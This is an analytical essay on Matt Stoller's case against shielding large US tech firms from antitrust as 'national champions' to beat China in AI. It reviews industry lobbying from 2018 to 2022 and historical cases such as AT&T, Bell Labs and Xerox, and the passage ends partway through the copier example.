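# Matt Stoller's case against protecting Big Tech as "national champions" to beat China

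## The claim that America needs giant tech companies to beat China

Supporters of the national champion argument say the United States should leave its largest technology companies intact, because only companies that large can keep China from taking the lead in artificial intelligence (AI). A national champion is a company that a government protects or favours because it expects the company to beat foreign rivals. Executives at Facebook and Google brought the argument into American politics in 2018 and 2019, as calls to split up their companies grew. Trade groups, think tanks and former intelligence chiefs then used it in a fight over a set of bills in Congress. "Big Tech" usually means Google (owned by Alphabet), Amazon, Apple, Facebook (Meta since 2021) and Microsoft.

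Matt Stoller, who writes BIG, a newsletter about monopolies, is one of the argument's most persistent opponents. The newsletter has hundreds of thousands of subscribers, according to the podcast America's Why Project. Stoller wrote *Goliath: The Hundred Year War Between Monopoly Power and Democracy*, and as of February 2026 he was director of research at the American Economic Liberties Project, a group that advocates stronger antitrust enforcement (Economic Populist, *Weekly Rewind*, 2026). He earlier advised the Senate Budget Committee and, during the financial crisis, worked for a member of the House Financial Services Committee, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Matt Stoller* page. He belongs to the antimonopoly movement, also called neo-Brandeisian after the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, which holds that concentrated private power threatens democracy as well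 as raising prices. The movement's best-known official was Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden.

Antitrust is US law against monopolisation and anticompetitive mergers, enforced mostly by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. Enforcers have to show harm to consumers or abuse of market power, as Philstar's *Zuckerberg to urge US to update 'rules for the internet'* (2020) noted, so being big is not in itself an offence. If they win, a judge can forbid a practice, order the company to sell a division, or make it license its patents to others, free or for a set fee (compulsory licensing). Many cases end earlier in a consent decree, a court-approved settlement in which the company accepts conditions and the government drops its suit.

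Congress can also write new rules, and most of the fights between 2018 and 2022 were about those. In *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech*, the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman (2020) lists what reformers wanted: to unwind past mergers, separate platforms from the businesses that operate on them, make platforms treat all sellers alike, and pass privacy rules. Only the first two would split a company, but the companies' allies have used the case against breakups to oppose much milder measures too.

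### The argument and its best case

Spelled out, the argument has four premises.

1. Leadership in AI decides which country will hold military and economic power.
2. Progress in AI needs resources that only the largest firms have.
3. Antitrust action would shrink those resources.
4. China will not restrain its own giants.

The conclusion is that the United States should hold back from antitrust action against Big Tech. The argument would protect a monopolist whether or not it had broken the law, because none of the premises depend on that.

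Few people assert all four premises together. Sitaraman, who wants to break the companies up, found two versions of the argument circulating by early 2020. In one, the United States and China are in an AI arms race, and America needs the big companies to win it. In the other, which need not involve AI, Chinese companies take over world markets once American ones are weakened. He attributes the market version to Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, and cites Google's former chief Eric Schmidt for the broader appeal to technological competition with China.

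The fullest statement of this claim comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank led by Robert Atkinson, who debated Stoller on the question in 2020. ITIF's 2024 essay, *America Needs Big Tech to Beat Big China*, replied to Khan's argument that past antitrust cases made American industry more inventive. ITIF argues that the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidised semiconductor plants, was a one-time measure because the national debt will force austerity for the foreseeable future. Chinese companies, meanwhile, have government funding. If Washington cannot match it, ITIF reasons, American companies must fund the research from their own revenues, and those with the most revenue to spend are the ones Khan was pursuing.

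By ITIF's count, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple were five of the world's six biggest spenders on research and development in 2021, along with Huawei. Together the five American companies outspent the top 81 Chinese-owned firms combined. ITIF's *Tip of the Iceberg* (2025) puts their 2024 spending at $227 billion, more than the federal government's entire non-defence research budget. ITIF accepts that start-ups matter, but thinks many of them lack the scale and money to withstand Chinese competitors.

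The argument for protecting large tech companies depends on the budget point more than it may seem to. Someone could accept that AI decides national power and is enormously expensive, and still conclude that the government should pay for the research and let the companies compete. Sitaraman holds roughly this position, favoring both strong competition and public investment in research. ITIF answers that the public money will not be there. If that forecast is wrong, the argument from costly research to protected companies is missing a major step.

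A second argument from scale concerns defence contracts. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) pointed to JEDI, a global cloud computing system that the Pentagon was then planning for use on battlefields. The Pentagon found only two eligible bidders, Amazon and Microsoft. This is better evidence for the second premise than a research total, because it concerns a specific job that smaller firms could not take on. But a buyer with only two possible suppliers is dependent on them in the way Sitaraman warns about. Carnegie itself wanted the risks of keeping the companies whole weighed alongside the risks of splitting them.

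ITIF's figures offer the weakest support for the third premise. They cover all kinds of research, not just AI, and they measure current spending, which doesn't show what would happen after an antitrust case. If a court made Meta sell Instagram, Instagram would keep its engineers and advertising revenue, and some of that revenue would presumably still pay for research. ITIF has to show that the separate companies would do less research than the combined company did. As evidence, it blames antitrust action for the decline of RCA, AT&T's Bell Labs and IBM, so much of the dispute with Stoller is about what happened to those companies.

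ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists all five companies among donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. Readers can check the essay's figures and choice of cases, and the funding is a reason to do so with some care, but it does not determine whether they are right.

### How the companies and their allies used it, 2018 to 2022

On 10 April 2018, Zuckerberg appeared before the Senate after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of 87 million Facebook users. The argument became public by accident when an Associated Press photographer took a picture of his open binder during a break. The binder contained a prepared reply under a heading about breaking up Facebook: "US tech companies key asset for America; break up strengthens Chinese companies." Bloomberg Law's *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup* (2018) reported that the reply was for use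 if a senator raised the subject.

Zuckerberg's spoken remarks were about privacy. Quartz's *Zuckerberg’s talking points* quotes him telling Senator Orrin Hatch that the law should require special consent for face recognition but leave American companies room to innovate, or they would fall behind Chinese competitors. The question at the time was whether Congress would regulate personal data, and the committee had no breakup measure before it that day. Congress passed no general privacy law in the years that followed. Quartz also found the warning odd, since Zuckerberg had spent years courting Beijing in the hope of getting Facebook into China.

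By May 2019, Senator Elizabeth Warren, then running for president, had a plan that could have made Facebook spin off Instagram and WhatsApp, and the Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes had just published an essay calling for a breakup. Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, responded in a television interview on 17 May. Her main argument was that splitting up the company would not fix problems with election security, content or privacy, but new rules for the internet would (CNBC, 2019). She brought up China only when the interviewer asked whether Facebook was preparing for an antitrust battle. She said she had heard in private meetings with both parties that people in Washington were also worried about the size of Chinese companies, and realised that "those companies are not going to be broken up".

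Two days later Schmidt, who had a month left on Alphabet's board, told *The Daily Telegraph* that he saw no legal basis for a breakup and that one would raise prices. He also said that Chinese companies were growing faster and had more users than others, in remarks reproduced in Boing Boing's *Big Tech*. The *Telegraph* reported that he was worried "regulatory bias" in the United States and Europe was helping China. Warren did not win the nomination, and Congress never voted on her plan. The Open Markets Institute's *Why Monopolies Abroad Don’t Justify Monopolies at Home* (2019) already described the China defence as a talking point that platform monopolists increasingly used.

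Zuckerberg used the argument again that October for Libra, a digital currency that Facebook wanted to launch. He warned a congressional hearing that China was moving quickly on a similar idea. Regulators were not persuaded, and the company eventually gave up the project.

The most prominent occasion for this argument was a hearing on 29 July 2020, the sixth in the House antitrust subcommittee's investigation of online platforms. Zuckerberg testified alongside Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Tim Cook of Apple and Sundar Pichai of Google. In his written testimony, Zuckerberg (2020) called Facebook a proudly American company and warned that China was exporting an internet built on very different ideas. Grady McGregor's *Big Tech is likely to defend its dominance* (2020) observed that none of the others went so far. Pichai linked Google's success to America's technological edge. Bezos mentioned the Chinese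 retailer Alibaba and Cook mentioned Huawei, but as competitors. This supports the ordinary antitrust defence that a company with strong rivals is not a monopoly, which does not depend on any claim about national power.

The executives did not persuade the subcommittee, whose members concluded that the companies used their market power to crush new entrants. In June 2021 a bipartisan group introduced five bills, which the Judiciary Committee approved that month. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would stop the largest platforms from favouring their own products. The Ending Platform Monopolies Act went furthest and could force companies to give up lines of business. The other three would restrict acquisitions, make it easier for users to move their data to a rival service, and raise merger filing fees.

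In September the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, responded with a white paper on national security. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, goes through the white paper bill by bill. The CCIA objected that the merger limits would restrict American companies while leaving foreign rivals free to make acquisitions, that the data rules could require platforms to share information with foreign entities, and that the ban on self-preference would make it harder to resist malicious activity. The merger objection is a version of the third premise. The other two concern leaks and cybersecurity, which Congress could in principle have addressed by redrafting the bills without giving up on competition.

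A letter from twelve former security officials followed on 15 September, asking House leaders to pause the bills and study their effect on competition with China. The signatories included Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, and two former directors of national intelligence, Dan Coats and John Negroponte. According to Axios' *Ex-intel officials claim antitrust could hurt U.S. in China tech race* (2021), they argued that Beijing deliberately builds up national champions, and that Congress was about to restrict America's leading firms while leaving Huawei, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba untouched.

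Axios pointed out that the argument omitted China's crackdown, then under way, on its own technology companies. Beijing had stopped the record-setting share offering of Jack Ma's Ant Group, and regulators were reportedly seeking to break up its payments app, Alipay. This weakens the fourth premise as Sandberg had put it, because a Chinese giant was facing a breakup. A defender can still make the narrower claim that a government can discipline its companies without meaning to weaken them abroad. AI Now notes that some scholars read the crackdown as the state bringing private firms into line with its industrial policy.

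Axios found that several of the letter's twelve signatories sat on the boards of organisations that took money from, or did work for, technology firms. *Politico*, according to AI Now, found that all twelve had ties to organisations that Big Tech funded or was linked to. *Big Tech Monopolies Endanger American Security* (2022), later published by Stoller's employer, the American Economic Liberties Project, says all twelve had financial ties to the companies themselves, a stronger claim than the finding AI Now describes. Even the weaker finding counts against the letter, because much of its authority came from its signatories' careers, but it has no bearing on whether the letter's premises are true.

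Critics disputed the claim's premises. David Cicilline, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, told Axios that the lack of competition was causing a dangerous decline in innovation. In October, the American Economic Liberties Project (2021) and four allied groups wrote to the same House leaders that the United States could never beat China on market size or state direction of companies, and should compete through open markets instead. President Biden's executive order in July had also rejected domestic monopoly as an answer to foreign monopolies. EFF, the digital rights group, recalled that AT&T had tried the same defence in 1981, when its lobbyists persuaded the Defense Department that national security required a single telephone network. The Justice Department continued its case, and AT&T agreed to a breakup the next year.

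By 2022 the fight had narrowed to the American Innovation and Choice Online Act. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it in January, though Senator Dianne Feinstein voiced security concerns during the session. The industry group TechNet backed her the same day in *Fact Check Sen. Feinstein Is Right to Raise National Security Concerns*, citing the officials' letter. Apple said the bill would give foreign competitors a structural advantage. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank with technology funding, warned against breaking up America's "national champions", according to Kevin Klyman's *US tech giants are playing up the China threat*. The bill dealt with how platforms treat other people's products and did not order a breakup.

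In April, a group that included James Clapper, a former director of national intelligence, and Michael Morell, who had also signed the September letter, sent another letter asking Congress to have the armed services, intelligence and homeland security committees review the bills. Whether or not the signatories intended it, each extra review would have created another opportunity for the bills to stall. Robert O'Brien, President Trump's former national security adviser, and John Ratcliffe, another former director of national intelligence, wrote that China would welcome any federal action that diminished the American industry. O'Brien also argued against the antitrust bills on cable news and in several opinion columns, according to Fang, an investigative journalist.

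The Senate never held a floor vote, and the bill expired with that Congress in January 2023. Of the five House bills, only the one on merger filing fees became law. Klyman had thought the bill's prospects uncertain, partly because of the perception that it might help China, but opponents made other arguments too. The think tanks that wrote to Congress in June 2021 had mainly warned that the bills would spoil products people liked. Gizmodo's *Here's Who Funds the Tech Think Tanks* reported that all of these think tanks had funding from the companies concerned. Nobody has shown which argument did more to stop the bill, though the companies evidently thought the China argument worth keeping, since they were making it again in 2025.

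## Stoller's case that corporate size is not national strength

Stoller gave his main answer to the national champion argument in February 2020, when Senator Marco Rubio's staff invited him to debate Atkinson in Congress. He published his remarks in his newsletter as *National Champs or National Chumps*. Atkinson had co-written *Big Is Beautiful* (2018), a book in praise of large companies, with Michael Lind. *The Truth About Big Business*, a hostile review in Washington Monthly, quotes the book's central claim that "on virtually every measure, big business is superior to small".

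Stoller's remarks are about American industry in general. He begins by naming Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft as companies that use the national champion argument, but his examples are mostly cars, aircraft, munitions, oil and telephones. He does not discuss AI, so anyone who cites the text in the dispute over AI is extending it. Stoller had made part of that extension himself four months earlier in *How Autocracy Comes to America* (2019), a newsletter about cloud computing and social networks.

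### Technical scale and legal scale

Stoller first disputes the premise that only the largest firms have the resources progress needs. He thinks people use "economies of scale" to mean two different things. Technical scale is the efficiency or innovation that comes from bringing people and capital together in one operation, such as a large factory. Legal scale is the size of the corporation that owns the operations. A holding company can own dozens of factories and use its market power to raise prices while running them all badly.

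Stoller uses General Motors in the early 1990s as his example. GM was about three times the size of Honda, but its average plant made 206,000 vehicles a year, while Honda's Japanese plants averaged 650,000. Stoller says GM's plants were about 40% less productive than Honda's. *What's the right size for an assembly plant?*, a study of the car industry, similarly found that Japanese assembly sites appeared to use capital more efficiently than those of the three big Detroit companies. It recommends larger plants for Detroit, which GM could have built without becoming a larger company.

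So a big corporation does not necessarily have big, efficient factories. But the figures don't show that a small company could run a big factory. A company has to sell 650,000 cars a year to keep one such plant busy, and Honda was among the world's large carmakers. The two companies being compared also differed in many ways besides size.

The internet is Stoller's better example of scale without a large owner. Computer companies such as DEC, Wang and Xerox each promoted their own closed networks, but the internet outgrew them all. It ran on TCP/IP, a shared set of rules that came out of government research in the 1970s, and no corporation owned it.

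Stoller also thinks large companies are slow to use new ideas. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, complained to his sales committee in 1925 that the company too often acted on its decisions only after competitors forced it to. *Big Tech's National Security Red Herring* (Ellis and Frederick, 2022), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, adds an economic reason that Kenneth Arrow gave in 1962. When a dominant company invents something, the new product replaces some of its existing sales, so the company gains less than a newcomer would.

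Atkinson and Lind answer that high profits pay for research, as they did in the famous corporate laboratories of the last century. The Federal Reserve economist Ryan Decker (2019), reviewing their book *Big is Beautiful*, agrees with much of it, including that larger firms are more productive on average and that most small businesses never try to invent anything or to grow. But he objects that they ignore the age of firms. Each year a handful of young companies contribute a great deal to jobs and innovation, and since most companies start small, policies that favour large firms protect incumbents from them. Decker also finds their arguments inconsistent. They say concentration is harmless because it has not raised large firms' profit rates, but elsewhere they say large firms are valuable because their higher profits fund innovation.

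Evidence from abroad does little to support Atkinson and Lind. In *Japan and the Bigness Mystique*, Saxonhouse found no close link between the size of firms and a country's ability to compete, and noted that small enterprises had long thrived in Japan. This evidence counts against shielding a company from competitors because it is large, though it does not justify breaking one up for that reason.

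### Does AI need one owner for everything?

In his 2019 newsletter, Stoller was replying to Jon Bateman, a Carnegie analyst and former intelligence official who had cited the Pentagon's JEDI contract as a job that only giant companies could do. Stoller saw no reason why Amazon's cloud business had to belong to a retailer, or why Microsoft had to own its cloud business, Azure. He made a similar point about network effects, the value that each new user adds for the others. Instagram and Facebook each have a network effect, and owning both does not create another. He accepted that some parts of these companies, such as data centres joined by software, belong together for technical reasons, and contrasted them with divisions that share only a brand and a head office.

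Training a leading AI model is a clear case of technical scale. A developer runs a huge number of linked chips on a single job for weeks or months, and if a court split the cluster between two owners, both might be unable to train the same model. Stoller's distinction therefore does not support breaking up a training operation. If anything, his admiration for Honda's enormous plants is a reason to keep one intact. The remaining question is whether the cluster's owner also has to own a search engine, a cloud business and an advertising network.

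A company's size might help it develop AI. Google uses its own chips and data centres for search, cloud customers and AI, so the connection between its size and its AI is partly technical. Its products also generate data. Advertising profits can pay for expensive models long before the models earn anything. This point applies Atkinson and Lind's argument about research to AI.

Companies can get some of the advantages of size through contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic, which did not start with a search or cloud business, trained leading models on rented computing power. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argued in a 2020 Brookings paper that the large platforms were hoarding data other innovators needed, and that America would out-innovate China only if those innovators got access to it.

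The giants' money is harder to replace. Microsoft invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google invested heavily in Anthropic. The success of OpenAI and Anthropic shows that a leading laboratory can be a separate company, but not that it could have raised as much if the giants had been smaller. A defender of common ownership would have to show that other investors would not have provided the money. The size of a training run is not enough to show this, because it only determines how much money is needed.

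### Hidden risk

Stoller argues that high revenue and large research budgets, which supporters of national champions count as national assets, can hide a company's decay. He also says that relying on a monopoly means "putting all your eggs in one basket". If he is right, antitrust action that shrinks a large company may weaken the country less than expected, because those figures overstated the company's strength.

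Atkinson and Lind had used Boeing as a leading example of the benefits of scale. Boeing's revenue passed $100 billion for the first time in 2018. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, and regulators grounded the model. Stoller describes Boeing as a roll-up of aerospace companies whose market power had disguised its declining ability to make aircraft.

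Other explanations fit Boeing's decline at least as well. McMillan (2024), in *The Transformation of Boeing from Technological Leadership to Financial Engineering and Decline*, emphasises management, governance and a turn towards finance. Size alone also can't explain why Boeing declined and Airbus did not. Airbus is huge too, it shares the market for large airliners with Boeing, and European governments built it up as a champion against American manufacturers. Stoller could still make the more modest argument that weak competition let Boeing's bad management go on for longer.

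His evidence from the defence industry is stronger. In *America's Monopoly Crisis Hits the Military*, Stoller and Kunce (2019) describe a 1993 dinner at which William Perry, then deputy defence secretary, told contractors that the shrinking post-Cold War budget could not support them all. The number of prime contractors, which deal directly with the Pentagon on major systems, fell from 16 to six. CSIS's *Why Is the U.S. Defense Industrial Base So Isolated* cites different figures from a later Pentagon study, in which the number fell from 51 to fewer than ten.

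By 2018 a Pentagon review had found dozens of military items with one or two American producers, or none. Mortar tubes came from a single production line, and China was the sole supplier of several chemicals used in munitions and missiles. Stoller and Kunce also describe TransDigm, a company that buys the only makers of obscure aircraft parts and has raised some prices as much as eightfold. Stoller told an audience in 2020 that in such markets China only has to gain control of the one remaining producer.

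In *The Myths of the Last Supper*, Mullins (2025), a former Pentagon adviser, argues that the defence industry would have consolidated without the dinner. During the Reagan build-up, many manufacturers lost commercial customers to foreign competition and came to depend on military orders. The number of industries that sent at least a tenth of their output to defence rose from 21 in 1977 to 45 in 1985. When the defence budget fell, those companies were in trouble whatever Perry told them. Mullins accepts that the Pentagon may have sped up the mergers and prevented some necessary antitrust scrutiny, and she too wants the government to maintain competition. Her account weakens Stoller's explanation of how the suppliers disappeared more than it weakens his warning about the result.

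A sole supplier can also be a small company. Bill Hickey, a metal processor whom Stoller and Kunce interviewed, said that a high-end foundry cannot survive on castings for three submarines a year and needs commercial customers as well. He blamed buyout firms for moving that commercial business to China. Tariffs or government orders might bring it back, but breaking up a prime contractor would not. Stoller and Kunce recommend tariffs and public investment alongside antitrust.

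Some critics think the antimonopoly movement blames concentration for too much. Stoller cites rising concentration in three-quarters of American industries and connects it to weak productivity growth, fewer new firms and regional inequality. He dismisses the work of economists who disagree as "parlor tricks". Noah Smith, an economics writer who used to support the movement, replies in Noahpinion's *I'm kind of over the whole "Anti-monopoly" movement* (2026) that researchers still dispute whether market power has risen much, because the answer depends on how they define a market and measure costs. Decker had reported a related problem, that in one widely cited study the gap between prices and costs grew most in the sectors where concentration had grown least. The outcome of this dispute affects Stoller's claims about the whole economy but not the Pentagon's list of missing suppliers.

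In AI, the nearest equivalent to depending on a sole supplier of missile chemicals is an agency depending on one company's models or computers. Stoller noted in 2019 that the CIA, which had bought its cloud services from Amazon, was trying to move to several providers. An agency can make this change through its purchasing, without an antitrust case, as long as several capable suppliers exist.

### Divided loyalty

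Stoller also disputes the assumption, made by supporters of national champions, that American companies will use their strength on America's behalf. He cites Lee Raymond of Exxon, who was asked why he would not build more refineries at home for the sake of national security and replied, "I'm not a U.S. company". According to a Carnegie Endowment page, the remark comes from Steve Coll's book *Private Empire*. Stoller adds that Disney makes films to suit Chinese censors. Neither company develops leading AI models, so in 2020 this part of his argument was about multinational business in general.

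Two years later the American Economic Liberties Project applied this argument to Big Tech in the report *Big Tech Monopolies Endanger American Security*. When the Project released the report, Stoller, its research director, said the companies had repeatedly put their market power ahead of American interests. Several of the report's examples concern AI. Google opened an AI centre in Beijing in 2017. The Project says Microsoft's research laboratory there was central to the growth of Chinese AI, and that half the people who wrote the laboratory's most cited paper later joined a Chinese company that Washington had put under sanctions. By 2021 a tenth of the AI laboratories of Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft were in China.

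Conservatives made the same case. In *Artificial Intelligence, Google, and China*, Bovard contrasted Google's Beijing office with its refusal to continue AI work for the Pentagon after employees protested. She quoted General Joseph Dunford, then the highest-ranking American officer, who told senators in 2019 that Google's work in China directly benefited the Chinese military. Ellis and Frederick considered Apple the most exposed of the companies because it assembled nearly all its iPhones in China and made almost a fifth of its revenue there. In 2017, Apple agreed to move Chinese users' data, along with the encryption keys, to servers in China.

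These lists repeat many of the same incidents, so they are not independent. The Project's list is also uneven. It includes opioid advertisements on Facebook, which have nothing to do with China, and it describes Google's withdrawal as leaving the Pentagon with no alternative supplier, although Palantir later took on much of the work. Ellis and Frederick acknowledge that Google has since relaxed its rule against military contracts. The remaining incidents still make it hard to treat the companies as reliable instruments of American policy.

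Atkinson and Lind can accept most of these facts and blame Beijing. In *Who Wins After U.S. Antitrust Regulators Attack?* (2018), they describe how China makes foreign companies hand over technology as a condition of doing business there. A smaller company would face the same demand, perhaps with less power to refuse. If Apple were half its size, it would still want Chinese factories and customers. Export controls and investment limits address the transfers directly and apply to companies of any size.

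Stoller does have an answer for conglomerates such as Amazon. He argued in 2019 that Amazon's retail business depended heavily on China, which gave Beijing leverage over its cloud business as well. Separating the two would remove that leverage over the cloud business, but a similar split wouldn't help a company like Apple, whose main product depends on China.

*Is Big Business Really That Bad?* (2018), which Atkinson and Lind adapted from their book, opens with Charles Wilson, the General Motors president whom Eisenhower nominated as defence secretary in 1952. At his confirmation hearing, Wilson told senators that he could hardly imagine a conflict between his company's interests and the country's. Decker doubts that those interests ever coincided. A large firm's rivals, suppliers and customers are part of the country too, and a policy that helps the firm can hurt them.

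### The cost of copying China

Stoller's last argument would hold even if every premise about AI and China were true. He describes China's system as a fusion of state and corporate power, and accuses Atkinson of wanting the same for the United States. He warns that a government that relies on a few giant companies ends up taking orders from them. He takes this point from Woodrow Wilson, who thought that a monopoly under government regulation would make sure it controlled the government.

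In the 2019 newsletter, Stoller criticised Bateman's proposal that national security officials advise antitrust enforcers and Congress on breaking up technology companies. He called this a veto, and objected that officials would be deciding behind classified barriers how Americans could organise their own markets. He summarised the proposal as "to protect us from China, we must become China". Bateman proposed only an advisory role, but if the officials' reasons were secret, outsiders would have trouble telling whether their advice amounted to a veto.

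The charge is weaker against Atkinson. Part of Stoller's evidence is that *Big Is Beautiful* quotes neo-Marxist scholars approvingly on competition, which tells us little about what its authors want the government to do. In the National Defense University's *Industrial Policy Debate*, Atkinson agreed with his opponent that an industrial policy should not give the government much power, and said his own would support strategic industries without picking winners. Two months after he debated Stoller, ITIF's *The Case for a National Industrial Strategy to Counter China's Technological Rise* (2020) asked Congress for a national strategy on advanced industries, an idea it credited to four senators from both parties, including Rubio.

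Still, Decker points out that the book proposes subsidies to help big American corporations compete with other countries' national champions. These subsidies are far from Chinese state control, but they tie the government's plans to companies that already dominate their markets and give those companies a reason to lobby for more.

Stoller and Atkinson both want the federal government to pay for new technology. In his 2020 remarks, Stoller praised the early 1960s, when research and development took up more than a tenth of the federal budget. He wants the government to spread the money among many competitors and use antitrust to keep any of them from taking over. He says this is how the United States became the world's technological leader between the late 1930s and the 1970s.

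## The historical examples and what they show

Stoller's history begins with Thurman Arnold, a Yale law professor who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division from 1938 to 1943. Lina Khan drew on the same history in 2025. Some of Stoller's examples hold up well, but others happened differently from how he tells them or had causes other than antitrust.

### Arnold's campaign and the war

Stoller says Arnold restructured American industry with 1,375 complaints in 40 industries. In antitrust law a complaint is usually the document that opens a lawsuit, so readers will probably picture 1,375 suits. But Hodges, who ran the Antitrust Division's complaints section, gives the same number in *Complaints of Antitrust Law Violations and Their Investigation* for complaints received from the public in the year to June 1939. Most came from small businessmen. One came from a Washington lawyer who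 was annoyed that four typewriter companies had all offered him the same trade-in price. The division filed 13 cases that year. If Stoller's figure comes from there, it counts letters and visits from the public, not lawsuits.

The campaign was still large. *Thurman Arnold* (Kolasky, 2013) reports that the record before Arnold was 23 antitrust actions in a year. Arnold brought 65 in his second full year and 71 in his third, and his staff grew from 111 to 496. An investigation of the building trades alone produced nearly 100 cases, and Arnold reported that lumber prices in one city fell 18% while his investigators were there.

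But Arnold's biggest investigations concerned housing, food and transport, and much of the work dealt with collusion. He considered large firms essential to mass production and wrote against using antitrust to break them up "regardless of their efficiency". His record shows that a country can enforce antitrust law aggressively and still become a technological leader, but it offers little evidence about whether splitting up big technology companies helps.

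Stoller adds that during the Second World War most major war industries had at least a dozen prime contractors. Government orders explain that at least as well as antitrust does, and Stoller himself says the government also paid for new machine tools. In *The Antitrust Laws in the Present Emergency*, Arnold (1941) argued that the Sherman Act, the main antitrust law, should serve the defence effort by removing restraints on production. But Time's *U.S. At War* reported that President Roosevelt shelved "for the duration" antitrust suits that interfered with production. According to Time, the attorney general had already promised not to prosecute industry committees that defence officials approved. The wartime example therefore supports buying from many suppliers more than it supports antitrust.

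### AT&T and the transistor

Stoller's best example is AT&T. He says its research arm, Bell Labs, invented the transistor but struggled to manufacture it because the company's leaders were preoccupied with their telephone monopoly. An antitrust suit forced AT&T to share its patents, and Fairchild Semiconductor, a small company in what became Silicon Valley, took the lead.

The order of events complicates this. Bell physicists built the first working transistor in 1947. In January 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its equipment. In April 1952, with the suit still open, Bell taught more than 100 people from about 40 companies how transistors worked and how to make them. Over 30 companies then bought licences, each paying a $25,000 advance on royalties. Only in January 1956 did the consent decree make 7,820 existing Bell patents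 available free of charge and bar Bell from businesses outside telecommunications.

So companies had transistor licences almost four years before the decree, but the lawsuit probably still mattered. Historians think Bell's managers licensed the transistor on easy terms to avoid drawing attention to their market power. In *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021) add that Bell's engineers also hoped outside companies would improve the device and that Bell would benefit. Gordon Moore, who co-founded both Fairchild and Intel, gave the 1949 suit much of the credit for the independent semiconductor industry. He connected Bell's liberal licensing to William Shockley's decision to leave and start a company in Palo Alto. Eight of Shockley's employees left in 1957 and founded Fairchild with money from an established firm, Fairchild Camera and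 Instrument.

Nagler and colleagues measured the effect of the 1952 licences by comparing how often later patents cited Bell's transistor patents and similar patents from other companies. Citations of Bell's patents jumped after 1952, and a later cut in royalties made no further difference. Access and training seem to have mattered more than price. Foreign companies benefited too. Sony, then a struggling young company, took a licence in 1953 and by 1957 had released a pocket radio that sold more than 1.5 million units.

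The best evidence on the 1956 decree comes from Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*. They matched 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 patents from other owners that had the same publication year, technology class and number of citations up to 1949. Both groups were cited at about the same rate until 1954. By 1955 Bell had offered to license its patents, and from then through 1960 other companies cited them 17% more than they otherwise would have. The increase was 32% among young, small companies and individual inventors, and about 6% among everyone else.

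The study has a good check on whether Bell's fields simply became more popular. The decree excluded General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse because they already had rights to Bell's patents, and their citations of those patents did not rise. The result also held when the researchers left out computer patents. Over the first five years, total patenting rose by about a quarter in technology categories that contained a Bell patent, relative to similar categories without one. Stoller's claim that follow-on patents "exploded" is too strong for these numbers, but he is right that small companies did most of the new work.

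The gains came almost entirely from outside telecommunications. About 42% of the patents concerned telephone equipment, and the study found no increase in follow-on invention in that field. Competitors could now use Bell's designs but had few customers, because Bell's local telephone companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. Watzinger and colleagues kept this conclusion in the version they published in 2020.

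The Pentagon was partly responsible for leaving that arrangement intact. It helped Bell get the lawsuit frozen in 1952 because of the Korean War. As defence secretary, Charles Wilson of General Motors later wrote that separating Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". This was an early form of the national champion argument, and the decree failed to increase innovation in the market that the argument protected.

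The government broke up the Bell System in 1984, after the period Stoller credits. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, found that US inventors then filed 19% more telecommunications patents a year than the trend in similar technologies would predict. Bell's own patenting fell by 24%, though its number of important patents did not. This is some evidence against ITIF's claim that antitrust caused the decline of Bell Labs. But patents filed by 1990 can't show whether the country lost basic research that takes decades to prove useful. In ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023), Watzinger and Schnitzer recommend a breakup only if the benefits are substantial and no cheaper remedy would achieve them.

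### Western Union, IBM and Microsoft

Stoller uses these companies to show that dominant firms miss or resist new ideas. He says the head of Western Union, the telegraph giant, dismissed the telephone as an "electrical toy", and that the company entered the business only after Bell began taking its customers. Bell sued for patent infringement, and Western Union left the telephone business in an 1879 settlement that gave Bell a monopoly of its own. Antitrust law had no part in this, because Congress did not pass the Sherman Act until 1890. Stoller also credits competition in the 1870s with the quadruplex telegraph, which sent four messages over one wire, but Thomas Edison developed it with Western Union's backing, so the company deserves some credit too.

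Stoller's evidence on Microsoft is thin because it rests on one secondhand remark. A consultant told him that someone connected with the company had said Microsoft stifled more innovation internally, to protect its most profitable products, than it did in the wider market. The remark fits Kenneth Arrow's point about incumbents.

IBM's record on innovation is mixed. An IBM researcher, Edgar Codd, devised the relational database in 1970, and a newcomer, Oracle, beat IBM to market with one. But IBM had introduced the first commercial hard disk drive in 1956. In 1970 it became the first company to challenge Xerox's monopoly in plain-paper copiers, according to Mamrak (2023), in *Antitrust and (Foreign) Innovation*. That challenge came from a giant in a neighbouring industry, which does not fit a simple story in which small companies innovate and large ones don't.

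### Copiers and cars: the Japanese cases

Both sides cite Xerox to support their case. Stoller points to the graphical user interface, the screen of windows and icons that Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory developed in the 1970s and Apple turned into a mass-market product. Xerox sold its own computer with such an interface, the Star, in 1981, but it was too expensive for most buyers.

Atkinson's institute, ITIF, focuses more on the copier industry. Its *US Antitrust as an Anti-Competitiveness Weapon* (2025) describes a settlement that made Xerox hand over about 1,700 patents, along with drawings and blueprints. It says that within four years, Xerox's American market share fell from about 95% to less than 14%, and that Japanese companies took most of the share it lost.

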